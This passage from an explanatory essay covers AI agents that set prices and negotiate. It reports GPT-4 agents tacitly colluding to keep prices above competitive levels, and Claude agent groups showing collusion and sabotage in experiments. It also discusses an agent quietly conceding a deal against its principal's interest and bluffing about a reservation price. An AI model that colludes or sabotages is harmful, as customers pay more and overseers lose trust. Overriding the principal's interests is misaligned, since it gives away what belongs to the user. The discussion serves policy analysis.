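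Models can reach high prices without being told to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximize its own firm's long-run profit. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they saw past prices and kept notes on their plans. The agents soon settled on prices well above the competitive level, and their notes suggested that they avoided price cuts partly because cuts could start a price war.

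Small changes in the prompt had a large effect on prices. Agents set lower prices when the prompt reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales, but these prices were still above the competitive level. A manager could therefore unintentionally raise prices for customers by choosing one harmless-looking sentence over another.

The threat of retaliation keeps prices high, just as it sustains cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent that cooperates until the other side defects may therefore be well suited to both a long-term relationship with a supplier and a cartel. Tools that promote cooperation can also lead to high prices, as binding contracts did for Tewolde and colleagues' agents in the traveler's dilemma.

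GPT-4 dates from 2023, but newer models can also collude. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion, coordination failures and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. These experiments didn't repeat the GPT-4 pricing study, so they don't show whether current models would raise prices as much.

Tacit collusion is hard to punish under American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and two agents that only watch each other's prices may never agree on anything. If the agents exchange messages about prices, their firms could face a price-fixing case. A firm can reduce that risk by preventing its selling agents from contacting competitors. A stronger check would be to test whether an agent keeps its prices above the competitive level in a simulated market where that level is known. But a firm that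 profits from high prices has little reason to run this test, so regulators may have to require it.

### Loyalty to the principal or fairness to the other side?

Anthropic has been asking law firms how an agent should bargain for its user without being unfair to the other side. Colliander, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the company wants to understand how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. It is also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious the agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic declined to comment.

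There is a strong argument for loyalty, because the agent is spending its principal's money and the other side can have its own agent. The Project Swap researchers draw a comparison with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients. An agent that quietly concedes because it considers a deal too one-sided is giving away something that belongs to its principal. A firm that found this out would have good reason to stop using the agent.

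The argument that hard bargaining is fair assumes that the other side can look after itself. In Project Deal, people with a weaker agent got worse deals and didn't reliably notice, which casts doubt on that assumption. Unlike a lawyer, a developer may also have its model representing both sides of the same negotiation. If the developer makes every copy more ruthless, whatever one user gains on price another user loses, and both lose when a deal fails as a result.

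An agent may also lose little by showing some consideration for others. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report on Project Swap, describes how some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted lower-ranked books so that every agent could bring one home. Ruthless agents gained only 0.02 more than the others. But these were employees swapping books they wanted to give away, and a supplier negotiating its largest contract of the year could lose far more by being considerate.

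Lawyers already have a partial answer, which treats honesty and generosity separately. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to the other side. The rule's official comment says that estimates of value and statements about what settlement a client would accept don't usually count as material facts. An agent that followed this rule could hide or even bluff about its principal's reservation price, but it couldn't invent a rival offer. The rule wouldn't require it to leave the other side a larger share.

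For AI agents, this would make honesty a fixed limit and let the principal decide how generous to be. According to Colliander, Anthropic has explored an idea that fits this approach, in which the user signs a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. A firm that wants to keep a small supplier in business could then authorize its agent to pay more than necessary, so the agent wouldn't have to guess how generous to be. But the supplier doesn't sign that document, so if its own agent is too weak to recognize a bad deal, any protection has to come from the law or from limits the developer builds into the model.
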